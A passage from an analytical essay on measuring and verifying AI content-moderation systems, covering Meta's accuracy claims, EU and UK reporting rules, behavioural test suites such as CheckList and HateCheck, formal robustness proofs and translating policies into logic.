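In 2026, Meta began to replace much of its human moderation with language models. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement from November in which the company said that, on average, the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content and find 10% more actual violations.

Meta counts mistakes by comparing a system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", according to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). This is sensible, and similar to Berry's proposal to judge a system by how well people do. But it means that a "mistake" is a disagreement with an expert, and Meta doesn't report how often the experts disagree with each other. The models also learned from human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta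 employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. If reviewers and experts share a misreading of the policy, a model that learned it will score well.

Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the figures come from internal tests that nobody has independently verified. It found no account of the method, the definition of an error or the languages tested. The sample size also matters. If people made 100 mistakes and the models made 87 on a separate sample of the same size, the difference could easily be chance. The human reviewers would have to make about 425 mistakes before a 13% reduction was statistically significant in such a comparison. Meta can afford a test that large but hasn't said whether it ran one.

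Readers also can't tell from the percentages how good the systems are without knowing how many violations people find. A system that finds 10% more than people do would find 660 of every 1,000 violations if people find 600, but only 220 if people find 200.

Meta employees who spoke anonymously to The Guardian gave a much worse account. According to Dupré, they said the systems often misunderstand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also said cuts to the moderation teams have made wrongful removals harder to reverse. Infobae reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, documented 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Infobae cautions that these incidents don't prove that each decision was wrong or that AI caused it. The increase could also come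 from better documentation.

The employees and the company could both be right. Suppose that 90% of the test posts are in English, that people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and that the new systems make 20% fewer mistakes than people in English but 50% more in other languages. The systems then make 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 times as many mistakes as people on the test, or 13% fewer. The total number of wrongful removals could also rise. If the systems make 13% fewer mistakes per decision but twice as many decisions, the total number of mistakes rises by 74%.

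Meta's results suggest that performance varies a lot between policies. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, Meta found that its systems caught twice as many violations as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the tests are comparable and the average improvement is only 13% and 10%, the systems must do much worse in some other areas. The employees' accounts aren't a random sample, so they can't establish an error rate either, but they do suggest which results Meta should publish separately, starting with those for languages other than English.

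### What platforms have to report

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must do so twice a year and, under Article 42, separately for each official EU language. The EU has 24 official languages, so showing that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of violations in each would take 7,176 violating posts in total.

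The law doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues call the term open-textured and warn that platforms could choose whichever measure makes them look best. A platform using the classifier in the first section's table could truthfully report 97% accuracy, 67% recall or 50% precision. Wei and colleagues argue that "accuracy" in the law should mean precision and recall, because a wrongful removal interferes with freedom of expression and a missed violation may leave people exposed to discrimination. A platform that reported only F1 would hide which of these errors it makes more often.

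Even this reading doesn't settle which reference labels to use. The Act covers both illegal content and content that violates a platform's own terms, so the same removal could be correct under one standard and a mistake under the other. A platform could also measure accuracy by posts or by views, and take its reference labels from ordinary reviewers or from experts.

Meta began publishing its precision, the share of removals that were correct, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. With hundreds of billions of posts, that could still mean more than a hundred million mistakes in three months. The report doesn't give recall, the share of violating posts that were removed. This matters because precision alone is easy to raise by removing only the most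 obvious violations. Meta has also said it will start using AI to help measure prevalence. If the measuring model resembles the moderating one, both may miss the same posts.

TikTok claims that it removes 99.3% of violating content, according to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026). Taken literally, this figure is recall, which TikTok could know only by estimating how many violations it never found. The figure also doesn't cover wrongful removals. TikTok's automated systems flagged a Full Fact video that gave advice on avoiding misinformation about the conflict in the Middle East. TikTok rejected Full Fact's appeal, and confirmed a moderation error only after Full Fact wrote about the case. An error rate based on successful appeals would not have included this wrongful removal.

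Besides requiring reports, the UK's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a platform to use a particular detection technology. This power covers only terrorism and child sexual abuse material, and the technology must have met minimum standards of accuracy. In December 2024, Ofcom proposed basing these standards mainly on an audit of the developer's evidence, possibly with independent performance testing as well. An auditor who can inspect the test posts and their labels might notice wrong labels, which nobody can detect from a published percentage.

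## Tests built from single policy clauses

An auditor can't tell from a published accuracy figure which rules a classifier gets wrong. One way to find out is to write down individual behaviours that nearly everyone accepts, rather than a complete specification. Nobody has defined "attack", but hardly anyone would call the sentence "It was shameful of the mayor to call Sikhs vermin" an attack. The requirement to leave this sentence up is a very small partial specification that a program can check.

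### Three kinds of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this approach from software engineering to language models in a method called CheckList. Its three kinds of test all work for the invented clause about religion.

A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple inputs with a fixed expected label. For the sentence about the mayor, the label is 0. Testers can turn that sentence into a template, "It was shameful of the [OFFICIAL] to call [GROUP] vermin", and have a program fill in the blanks to produce hundreds of cases.

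An *invariance test* applies the invariance requirement described earlier. Testers take any post *x*, make an edit *e* that shouldn't matter, such as moving an incident from Tuesday to Wednesday, and require the same decision *D*:

D(e(x)) = D(x)

A *directional test* requires the output to move in a known direction, or at least not in the wrong one. If a post quotes an attack on Hindus and testers add "He should apologise for saying that", the score shouldn't rise:

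f(x + condemnation) ≤ f(x)

A classifier whose score falls from 0.97 to 0.95 passes, although it would take down both versions at most thresholds.

Invariance and directional tests compare a classifier's outputs with each other, so a platform can run them on a million unlabelled posts. However, a classifier that gives every post the same score would pass both kinds of test.

Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive or negative. The services failed 90% to 100% of cases like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Google's service gave a different result for 21% of tweets when only a place name changed. BERT, a research model, correctly classified 91.5% of ordinary test sentences containing a negation but failed 85% of the CheckList cases with the negation at the end. These models are long out of date,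 but the gap is another example of a systematic error that an overall score doesn't reveal.

Microsoft's team already had its own tests for negation but still found many bugs it hadn't known about in a five-hour CheckList session. In a separate experiment, 18 people each had two hours to test a model. Those given the full set of suggestions and templates found an average of 6.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those without help.

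### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a suite of fixed-label tests for hate speech. They listed 59 behaviours to test after interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate and reviewing earlier research. They kept 29, of which 18 are kinds of hate that a classifier should flag and 11 are kinds of harmless content that resemble hate. They left out humour because people disagree on when a joke is hateful, so the suite has no counterpart to the uncle joke about Hindus.

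Most of the cases come from templates filled in for seven groups, including Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators labelled each case, and their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. The team then dropped 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all other cases from the same templates, leaving 3,728. The high agreement reflects this focus on clear cases and doesn't mean that people would agree as often about real posts.

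The table shows the percentage of cases that three systems classified correctly in some of the tests. The systems are a BERT model trained on a public hate speech dataset and two commercial products, Perspective (from Google's Jigsaw) and SiftNinja (from Two Hat).

| Test | Right answer | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Flag | 87.2 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Implicit insults | Flag | 71.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
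| Quoting hate to denounce it | Leave up | 26.6 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Leave up | 12.8 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Neutral mention of a group | Leave up | 20.6 | 84.1 | 100.0 |

The invented clause makes an exception for quoting hate to denounce it, but Perspective wrongly flagged 84% of these cases, a kind of mistake one interviewee had complained about. SiftNinja did much better on them, but mainly because it rarely flagged anything. It caught only 9% of the hateful cases, so its success on the exceptions is little evidence that it can recognize them.

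Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of performance, because 68.8% of the cases are hateful and a program that flagged everything would score 68.8%. The BERT model in the table scored 63.2% and Perspective scored 76.6%.

### Later models on the same cases

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages, with 27 tests for most of them. It leaves out tests for reclaimed slurs and for innocent words that double as slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reports that the multilingual suite has 36,582 cases.

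Language models given a definition in the prompt can still fail on exceptions to it. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), the average error rate across several definitions for denouncements that quote hate was 94% with Llama 3, 85% with Flan-T5 and 77% with Mistral. Llama 3 missed only 5% of the hateful cases with slurs, so its labels seem to have depended mostly on the hateful words and little on how the writer used them. Today's best models are far more capable than these three and may do much better.

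*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) used HateCheck on four more recent models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. HateCheck repeats each template for different groups, so the same cases can also test for invariance. The paper's full title reports "measurement non-invariance", meaning the models don't measure quite the same thing when the group changes.

*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.85 on HateCheck for a model called SafePhi. If that is the F1 for hateful cases, a classifier that flagged everything would score 0.81, only slightly lower.

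### Facebook's guidelines one at a time

HateCheck follows its developers' own definition of hate speech. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HateModerate*, instead built tests from Facebook's policy of November 2022, which had 41 guidelines in four tiers of severity. They recruited 28 graduate students and collected examples for each guideline in six steps:

1. One student searched existing datasets for at least 200 violations of the guideline. For the ban on comparing people to filth, the search terms included "filth" and "dirt".
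2. If there were too few, the student wrote more or had GPT-3 write them.
3. Other students checked whether each example matched the guideline, and the team dropped any that even one of them rejected.
4. A program retrieved the 100 harmless examples most similar to the violations from DynaHate, a dataset with many examples that people wrote to trip up classifiers.
5. The team and GPT-3 added harmless examples where DynaHate had too few.
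6. Two students checked that each harmless example was related to the guideline. GPT-4 and another student then looked for mislabelled ones, and the team removed about 3.6% because they were actually hateful.

The final dataset had 7,704 examples, two thirds of them from DynaHate. Krippendorff's alpha for matching violations to guidelines was only 0.52, even though a single rejection was enough to exclude an example, which should have removed most of the doubtful cases. For most examples, the students reused the original dataset's label for whether the content was hateful, and that label was based on the dataset's own definition.

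Zheng and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective at two thresholds, and two freely available classifiers from Cardiff University and Facebook. Each cell gives the share of violations missed, then the share of harmless examples wrongly flagged.

| Tier | OpenAI | Perspective (0.5) | Perspective (0.7) | Cardiff | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most severe) | 22% / 31% | 35% / 65% | 62% / 43% | 38% / 39% | 40% / 52% |
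| 2 | 30% / 24% | 34% / 74% | 60% / 55% | 37% / 40% | 34% / 69% |
| 3 | 50% / 27% | 66% / 54% | 90% / 35% | 57% / 33% | 63% / 39% |
| 4 | 46% / 17% | 49% / 50% | 72% / 39% | 53% / 36% | 61% / 40% |

Every system missed more in Tiers 3 and 4 than in Tiers 1 and 2. The team chose harmless examples that look hateful, so these percentages don't estimate how often the systems err on real posts, which would require random samples. The developers also hadn't designed their systems to enforce Facebook's policy, so some of the failures reflect differences between Facebook's rules and theirs.

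The breakdown by guideline is more useful than the averages. The systems did especially badly on four guidelines, which cover treating people as objects, denying them jobs or other economic rights, admitting one's own prejudice, and advertising services that claim to change people's sexual orientation. DynaHate supplied only 3 to 17 examples for each of these, but at least 24 for every other guideline. A test set drawn only from DynaHate would barely have revealed these failures.

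Recording the guideline for each example also saves work when a platform rewrites its policy, as Meta did in January 2025. HateModerate has separate sets for two of the lines Meta deleted, on expressing dislike of a group and denying that the group exists, so annotators could start with those sets instead of rechecking all 4,796 violations.

### Whether a model reflects its dataset's definition

Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DefVerify*, compare models with the written definitions of the datasets used to train them. Their procedure has three steps:

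1. Break the definition into aspects, such as which groups it protects, whether these include dominant groups like men, and whether incitement to violence counts. Mark each aspect as included, excluded or not mentioned.
2. Train a model on the dataset and test it on a version of HateCheck that records these aspects for every case. The researchers expect an accuracy of about 80% or more wherever the definition gives an answer, and expect nothing in particular where it doesn't.
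3. If the model falls short, search the training data for a reason.

HateCheck's labels give immigrants the same protection as any other group, whereas Meta's policy now protects them only from the most severe attacks. A classifier that followed Meta's policy perfectly might therefore fail some of HateCheck's tests. Testers can use the recorded aspects to change the expected labels to fit the policy.

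Khurana and colleagues applied the procedure to six well-known datasets. Most of the resulting models did badly on aspects their dataset's definition explicitly mentions. Models trained on datasets with similar definitions didn't do noticeably better on each other's test data, so the written definition was a poor guide to what a model had learned.

A keyword search of the datasets sometimes suggested a simple cause, though it could not confirm one. In a dataset about racism and sexism, the word "black" appeared in only 64 training examples, 11 of them labelled racist. Another dataset's definition covers attacks on men, but its annotators had labelled one post calling men trash as hateful and two similar posts as not hateful.

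### Edits that shouldn't matter

A *metamorphic relation* is a required relation between the outputs for different inputs. Software engineers use such relations when they can't say what the correct output is, which is usually the case in moderation. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) bases its relations on how people disguise posts. Annotators judged 1,476 of 2,000 real messages in English and Chinese to be toxic, and 121 of those to be deliberately altered to evade moderation. From these, the team derived eleven relations, each stating that a toxic message should still count as toxic after a certain kind of change to its characters, words or whole sentences.

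The team applied these edits to messages that a system had already flagged and counted how many it then let through. On its worst relation, Google's Perspective let through 83.9% of the altered messages, Huawei's service 82.5%, and Baidu's about 50%. Huawei's and Baidu's services caught every altered message for some other relations.

Wang and colleagues then added 300 of the successful disguises to one model's training data. Before this retraining, between 12% and 81% of disguised messages got through, depending on the relation. Afterward, at most 5.9% did, and accuracy on ordinary messages stayed about the same. But the new test used the same eleven relations, so it doesn't show how the model would handle other relations.

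For images, researchers have measured which changes are harmless. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, require that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the model's either. About 2,000 participants saw images for a fifth of a second and said whether they showed a car. Some of the images had added frost, blur, noise or another of eight changes. The researchers measured each change on a scale from 0 (invisible) to 1 and looked for the point *t* at which people's performance dropped. For frost, this was 0.84. The requirement is then

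accuracy on images changed by up to t ≥ accuracy on the originals

A second version compares the model's answers before and after the change, so it needs no correct labels.

ResNet50, a standard image classifier, narrowly failed both versions for noise. Its accuracy fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61, so there may have been no real drop. It failed because Hu and colleagues require 95% confidence that accuracy didn't fall at all. Under this rule, a model that was exactly as accurate on the changed images would fail 95% of the time, however large the test. Allowing a small drop would make the requirement more reasonable.

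A moderation team could apply the idea by showing original and edited posts to different people and checking whether the share who say "violates" changes. The team would need about 390 people for each version to reliably detect a fall from 60% to 50% for one post. It could pool many posts, as the image study did, but a few edits that completely changed the meaning might not show up in the average.

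Text also lacks a good scale for measuring change. The number of changed words is a poor guide to the change in meaning, because adding "not" can reverse what a post says and a paraphrase can replace every word without altering it. Even for images, the limits depend on the dataset. The limit for frost was 0.84 on one set of images and 0.61 on another with much lower resolution.

### What a pass shows

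A test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of. HateCheck includes implicit insults, but its examples name the target group, so it doesn't cover posts like the earlier one about keeping children indoors since "that temple" opened. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the commercial services they tested always rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but they note that this only shows the services are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

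The number of cases can also make a test look more thorough than it is. HateCheck's test for explicit expressions of hatred has 140 cases, which would match 20 templates filled in for seven groups. If a classifier made no errors on 140 independent random posts, we could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 2%. With 20 posts, the bound would be about 14%. Even that bound is too optimistic here, because HateCheck uses hand-written templates rather than a random sample of real posts.

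Invariance tests depend on someone's judgement that an edit shouldn't change the classifier's verdict. The first section suggested swapping the names of religions, but "Don't let the Jews near the bank" draws on an old stereotype and "Don't let the Quakers near the bank" doesn't, so a classifier that treated them differently could be right. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 44% of the test cases from earlier automated methods were false alarms, because the edit had changed the meaning or broken the grammar. They had people rate whether 1,100 of their own edited messages were still toxic, and the average score was 4.51 out of 5. But a test program can make millions of edits, too many for people to check, and still try only some of the possible ones. A proof would have to cover every edit of a given kind.

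Clauses can also interact. The post "He called Hindus thieves, which is disgraceful. But what do you expect from a Catholic?" condemns one attack and makes another, so it should come down. A classifier could pass all the separate tests for attacks and for condemned quotations and still leave it up. HateCheck deliberately tests each kind of expression separately. Its 29 behaviours form 406 pairs and 3,654 groups of three, though many of these combinations wouldn't make sense.

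Developers can also train on a published suite, deliberately or not. OpenAI's moderation service failed only 1.1% of HateCheck's cases but 36.5% of the test half of HateModerate. OpenAI used public hate speech datasets for training but hasn't said which, so it may have trained the service on HateCheck. The gap could also exist because HateModerate is harder, since most of its examples come from DynaHate.

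Zheng and colleagues added half of HateModerate to the Cardiff model's training data, and its failure rate on HateCheck fell from 36.5% to 19.9%. On three ordinary datasets, the failure rate stayed the same or fell by at most two percentage points. The researchers treat HateCheck as an independent test, but HateModerate contains 457 cases copied from it. If a random half of those went into the training data, the model was tested partly on cases it had been trained on.

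A good ranking on such a test can influence which tools later studies use. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) chose OpenAI's tool partly because it did best on HateModerate, although the version tested there missed half of the Tier 3 violations. The researchers also checked the tool on their own data.

### What a failure shows

The usual reply to these objections is that a failed test is informative even when a passed one isn't. Röttger and colleagues say HateCheck can reveal a model's weaknesses but can't establish that the model is good in general. One counterexample refutes the claim that a classifier never flags people for condemning an attack, however many other posts it classifies correctly.

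This reply is strong and applies to most of the failures above. Perspective got 84% of the cases with quoted denouncements wrong, and annotators overwhelmingly agreed on the right answers. The problem therefore didn't depend on one disputed label, and a platform can recognize it as a fault without defining "attack".

A failed test counts against a classifier only if the expected label follows from the policy the classifier is supposed to enforce. Even then, the failure doesn't show how often the mistake affects real users. A platform choosing which of two mistakes to fix also needs to know how common each kind of post is.

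Developers can also turn failures into further tests. Microsoft's team already added examples to its tests whenever it fixed a bug that it or a customer had found. A moderation team could do the same after each successful appeal by writing a few variations of the post and keeping some of them out of the training data. The suite would grow to include cases its writers hadn't imagined, though only after the classifier had got them wrong.

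## Formal proofs and rule languages for parts of a policy

A test suite covers only the posts in it, even if it grows with every successful appeal, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Researchers have proved some properties of real classifiers, but not that any of them satisfies a clause like the one about religion. Others have written a policy's rules in a formal language so that a program can at least apply them consistently.

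### Proving that nearby inputs get the same label

Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, note that most work on verifying neural networks concerns one kind of property, *local robustness*. A classifier is locally robust at an input *x* if every input within a set distance ε of *x* receives the same label as *x*:

∀x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ label(x′) = label(x)

This is an invariance requirement, but it covers every change up to size ε, whereas a test tries only a sample of edits.

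A simple classifier shows how a proof can do this. Suppose it describes each post by three numbers, computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃, and flags the post if the score is above 0. If each number can change by at most ε, the score can change by at most (2 + 1 + 3)ε = 6ε. For a post that scores 0.5, ε = 0.05 keeps the score at 0.2 or higher, so the classifier flags every one of the infinitely many inputs in that range. With ε = 0.1, the score can fall to −0.1, so the classifier lets some of the inputs through.

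Neural networks are harder to verify because they aren't a single linear formula. In a common design, each neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. The network is linear once we know which neurons are on, but 128 neurons have 2¹²⁸ on-off combinations. Exact verifiers such as Marabou rule out most combinations without checking them one by one. Approximate verifiers such as ERAN compute bounds on the output, which is faster but sometimes fails to prove a property that is true.

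The formula for local robustness doesn't include the correct label. Suppose annotators wrongly labelled the survivor's post about the militia as a violation, and the classifier learned to flag it. A proof of robustness at that post would guarantee that the classifier also flags slightly different versions of it. A classifier that flags everything is robust at every input, for any ε.

A useful classifier can't be robust at every input, because one could then move from an attack to a holiday greeting in steps shorter than ε without the label ever changing. Someone therefore has to choose ε and the inputs at which to require robustness. For posts, the distance is between lists of numbers that a model computes from the words, so the requirement makes sense only if posts with similar numbers have similar meanings.

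### Verified regions with few sentences in them

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) tested how useful such proofs are for text. They used two datasets, one for recognising when users ask whether they are talking to a machine and one for recognising medical questions. Neither task is moderation, but people can phrase these questions, like insults, in countless ways.

A language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and a small network classified the embedding. The proofs cover only the small network. For each training sentence of the kind the network should recognise, the researchers drew a region around the embedding and had a verifier try to prove that the network labels every point in it correctly. They also edited these sentences, for example by misspelling, removing or reordering words, and counted how many of the edited versions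 had embeddings inside any of the regions.

| Regions | Verified: machine / medical | Edited sentences inside: machine / medical |
|---|---|---|
| Small cubes (ε = 0.005) | 88.67% / 97.86% | 1.95% / 0.09% |
| Larger cubes (ε = 0.05) | 0.00% / 5.00% | 38.47% / 28.49% |
| Boxes fitted to edited sentences | 1.80% / 50.09% | 47.67% / 28.74% |
| The same boxes, with a retrained network and an exact verifier | 45.12% / 82.24% | 47.67% / 28.74% |

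The verifier succeeded on nearly all the small cubes, but they contained almost no new sentences. Only 10 of 11,209 edited medical questions fell inside one. Casadio and colleagues call results like this "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". The embedding space is continuous, while sentences are separate points in it, so most of a region corresponds to no sentence. Nobody can turn an arbitrary point back into words to see what a region contains. This mismatch between regions and sentences is called the *embedding gap*.

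The boxes in the last two rows are a better approach. For each training sentence, the researchers embedded several edited versions and drew a box around them, so the region fits actual changes in wording. They then trained the network on the hardest points in such boxes. Both steps helped a lot, but the two percentages in the last row apply to different things. A new sentence has a guarantee only if it falls inside a box and the verifier succeeded on that box. If new sentences were spread evenly over the boxes, about 22% of the questions about machines and 24% of the medical ones would have a guarantee.

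The embedding gap also arises when a verified region contains sentences with different meanings. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a user who says they like chatting to humans and asks "are you one?" A language model rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the system's identity. If both sentences fall inside a verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier gives them the same label, which is wrong for the second.

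Two annotators compared 290 edited sentences with their originals to see how often edits change the correct label. They judged that 70% to 88% of a language model's rephrasings kept the original label, depending on the dataset and the annotator. They also disagreed about which edits kept it, with an agreement of only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So the formula's definition of "similar" depends in practice on annotators' judgement, which formal verification was supposed to avoid.

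Casadio and colleagues accept some false alarms because their classifiers are filters for a chatbot, and a chatbot that refuses a harmless question does little damage. They verify only regions for the kind of question they want to catch. Training the filter for this verification made it catch more of those questions. In a later experiment on the questions about machines, recall rose from 91% to 99%, but precision fell from 96% to 85%. A moderator with the same trade-off would remove more posts that comply with the policy. If the survivor's post fell inside a verified region of attacks, the verification would guarantee its removal.

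Model size is another obstacle. In Casadio and colleagues' survey of earlier work on text, the largest networks with deterministic proofs had about a million parameters. Guarantees that hold only with high probability had reached networks with about a billion. CoPE, which is small for a policy-reading model, has 9 billion parameters.

A platform can get some guarantees much more cheaply by changing the input. If a program converts every post to lowercase before the classifier sees it, capital letters can't affect the decision, and the proof takes one line. In general, if *g* maps a post and its edited version to the same text, then

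f(g(e(x))) = f(g(x))

for any classifier *f*, however large. The same trick works for invisible characters and for letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. It doesn't work for paraphrases, because nobody has a program that reduces every way of saying something to a single form.

### Patterns of neuron activity

Geng and colleagues argue that drawing regions around individual examples is the wrong way to specify a classifier, even for images. Their evidence comes from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They measure the distance between two images by the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One test image of a 1 was 0.53 away from the most similar training image. But within 0.2 of that training image, they found an altered version that the network classified as an 8. A verifier could therefore only approve a region that extended less than 0.2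 from the training image, which left the test image far outside. Such regions around the training images covered none of the test images.

They propose using the network's own neurons to define the region:

1. Run all the training images of a digit through the network, and record which neurons are on for each image.
2. If a neuron is on for at least 99% of the images, require it to be on. If it is on for at most 1%, require it to be off. Ignore the others.
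3. Ask a verifier to prove that the network gives the right digit for every possible input that meets these requirements, whether or not it resembles a training image.

For the digit 1, the proof succeeded, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 followed the pattern. The paper's claim to cover 84% of the data comes from this result. For the other digits, 71% to 82% of test images followed the corresponding pattern, but the paper reports the full proof only for the 1. Coverage rose to 99% with a looser pattern, which requires a neuron to be on or off only if it was in that state for every training image. But eight test images of other digits then also followed the pattern for a 1, and the verifier could construct inputs that followed the patterns of two digits at once.

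This is an advance because the guarantee extends to images that nobody used in building the specification. Geng and colleagues call the pattern a candidate machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in this dataset. However, it defines only what *this network* classifies as a 1. The paper includes a test image that follows the verified pattern for a 1 but is labeled 7. (The paper's table lists no such images at the 99% setting, so the example may come from a different pattern.) The image also looks like a 1 to people, so the label may be wrong, but the proof establishes only that the network outputs "1" for any image that follows the pattern.

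The same would apply to a moderation classifier that had learned to flag any post containing both an insult and the name of a religious group. Its pattern for violations would reflect that rule, and the survivor's post would probably follow the pattern. A verifier might correctly prove that the classifier flags every post with this pattern. Using the pattern as a specification resembles declaring the classifier itself to be the specification, except that the pattern covers only some inputs. A platform that retrained the classifier would also need to extract new patterns and repeat the proofs.

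Reliable patterns of neuron activity could still help a platform decide when not to trust a classifier. The platform could send a post to a person if the activity it produces matches no verified pattern. A pattern for permitted posts would probably be hard to find, though, because, as Casadio and colleagues point out, a class like "everything else" has no common meaning, unlike the digit classes. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) reports that most earlier work on neuron patterns found only statistical correlations with the network's predictions. Verification can confirm that a pattern always leads to a given prediction, but not that the prediction is right.

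### A policy language without exceptions

Formal policy languages formalize the rule itself rather than the classifier's arithmetic. *Moderator* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents one for administrators of image generators. The system changes the generator's parameters to make prohibited content harder for users to produce, rather than classifying finished images.

The first version of the language had the form "moderate [content] when [context] unless [exceptions]". It could express Facebook's rule against showing the internal organs of dead bodies except in medical settings. When the researchers tried it on more cases, they found that prohibitions and exceptions easily conflicted. For example, one policy might permit a photo of an operation as medical while another prohibits all images with blood, and the language doesn't determine which takes priority. The difference between content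 and context was also unclear.

The researchers dropped the "unless" part. In the final version, an administrator chooses a method (remove, replace or mosaic), describes one or more of an object, an action and a style, and gives a reason. For example, a policy can remove images of Tom Hanks advertising McDonald's but leave other images of him alone.

This is more precise than banning single words, but a policy that only lists what must be present can't express exceptions. It applies when everything it lists is present, so adding something to a matching image can't make it stop matching. With an exception, adding something does stop the match. "Hindus are all thieves" violates the clause about religion, but a post that quotes those words and condemns them doesn't. A list of prohibited combinations can express this only if one of them specifies that the condemnation is missing.

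The language allows any text in its fields, so an administrator can get around the restriction by writing "insulting a religious group without condemning the insult" as the action. But the exception is then in ordinary language, which the formal part of the policy doesn't interpret. A language model also helps determine what the terms cover. For example, it expands "Disneyland figures" to include Mickey Mouse and Donald Duck.

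Fourteen people acting as administrators needed an average of 2.29 attempts to write a policy that passed its tests, so the language is easy to learn. Enforcement was weaker. Of 32 users who tried to produce prohibited images, 65% failed within 15 attempts, but the rest succeeded after 8.3 times as many attempts as usual. The formal syntax makes the administrator's request clearer but doesn't guarantee that the generator's images will comply with it.

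Formal languages can include exceptions. Logicians have long had ways to write default rules that more specific rules override. Wang and colleagues dropped exceptions because exceptions made policies hard to combine, but a different language could have included a rule for resolving conflicts.

### Translating a policy into logic

Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, use a language of this kind, called answer set programming. In a simplified notation, the clause about religion might look like this:

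violates ← attack ∧ because_of_religion ∧ not exempt

exempt ← quoted ∧ condemns

The first line means that a post violates the policy if it attacks people because of their religion and nothing shows that it is exempt. The system works in three stages:

1. A large language model, Claude Opus 4.7 in the experiments, translates the policy document into rules like these. This happens once.
2. For each new case, a second language model receives a list of the facts to look for and fills them in. It doesn't see the full policy.
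3. A program called a solver applies the rules to the facts and derives the outcome.

The solver always applies the rules correctly, but for our clause it only combines the answers that a language model gives to four questions in the second stage. That model still has to determine whether the post is an attack, so the grounding problem remains.

Nair and colleagues tested the method on three sets of rules with mostly objective criteria and one with subjective ones. The table gives the range of accuracy across four models, compared with giving the model the policy text and no worked examples.

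| Task | Policy in the prompt | Policy as logic |
|---|---|---|
| Airline ticket and baggage costs | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 0–7% | 31% |
| Basketball salary rules | 25–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct ("safe" or "unsafe") | 95–96% | 93–97% |

A model can copy the weight of a bag from the question, and the solver does the difficult part, the arithmetic, perfectly. Workplace conduct is the closest of the four to moderation, and there the logic made no systematic difference. Rules such as "Do not work under the influence of drugs or alcohol" leave a solver almost nothing to work out. Nair and colleagues write that the model that extracts the facts "must make the judgment call".

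The experiment can't show how logic would do on a harder moderation policy, because the models already got 95% of the workplace cases right. A solver might be more useful for a policy with many interacting exceptions, but extraction errors would also add up. If a model answered each of the four questions about our clause correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right for only 81% of posts. Some mistakes wouldn't affect the outcome, but the method would have to do better than a model that reads the clause and gives a verdict directly.

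Another risk is that a mistake in the translation affects every case it applies to in the same way, so running the system again won't reveal it. In the tax results, all four models scored exactly 31%, although they differ greatly in size. The most likely explanation is that the logic program they shared had gaps, which Nair and colleagues acknowledge in some of their translated policies.

*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) trains a small model to translate policy documents into formulas that the Z3 solver can check. Amazon sells a similar service called Automated Reasoning checks. It turns a customer's document into logical rules, has a language model translate a chatbot's answer into the same vocabulary, and checks whether the answer is consistent with the rules. The result depends on how well the model translates the answer, so the service is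 better suited to checking whether an employee who has worked for 11 months qualifies for leave than to checking whether a joke demeans Hindus.

*interwhen* (2026) goes further towards a full proof. A language model writes a specification from the policy, then writes a program to check compliance, along with a machine-checkable proof that the program matches the specification. But the proof can't show that the specification matches the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which concerns rules for AI agents, says that a translation into logic "carries no formal guarantee", since the translator may leave out a clause, invent a rule or misstate a condition. It therefore treats checking the translation as a separate task, which includes confirming that at least one formal rule covers each requirement in the text. The translation is the step from informal to formal that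 Perlis said nobody can take by formal means.

Evidence on legal and moderation rules specifically is still limited. *NL2LOGIC* (2026), for instance, cites law and policy as motivation but tests its translations on three general datasets of logical inference.

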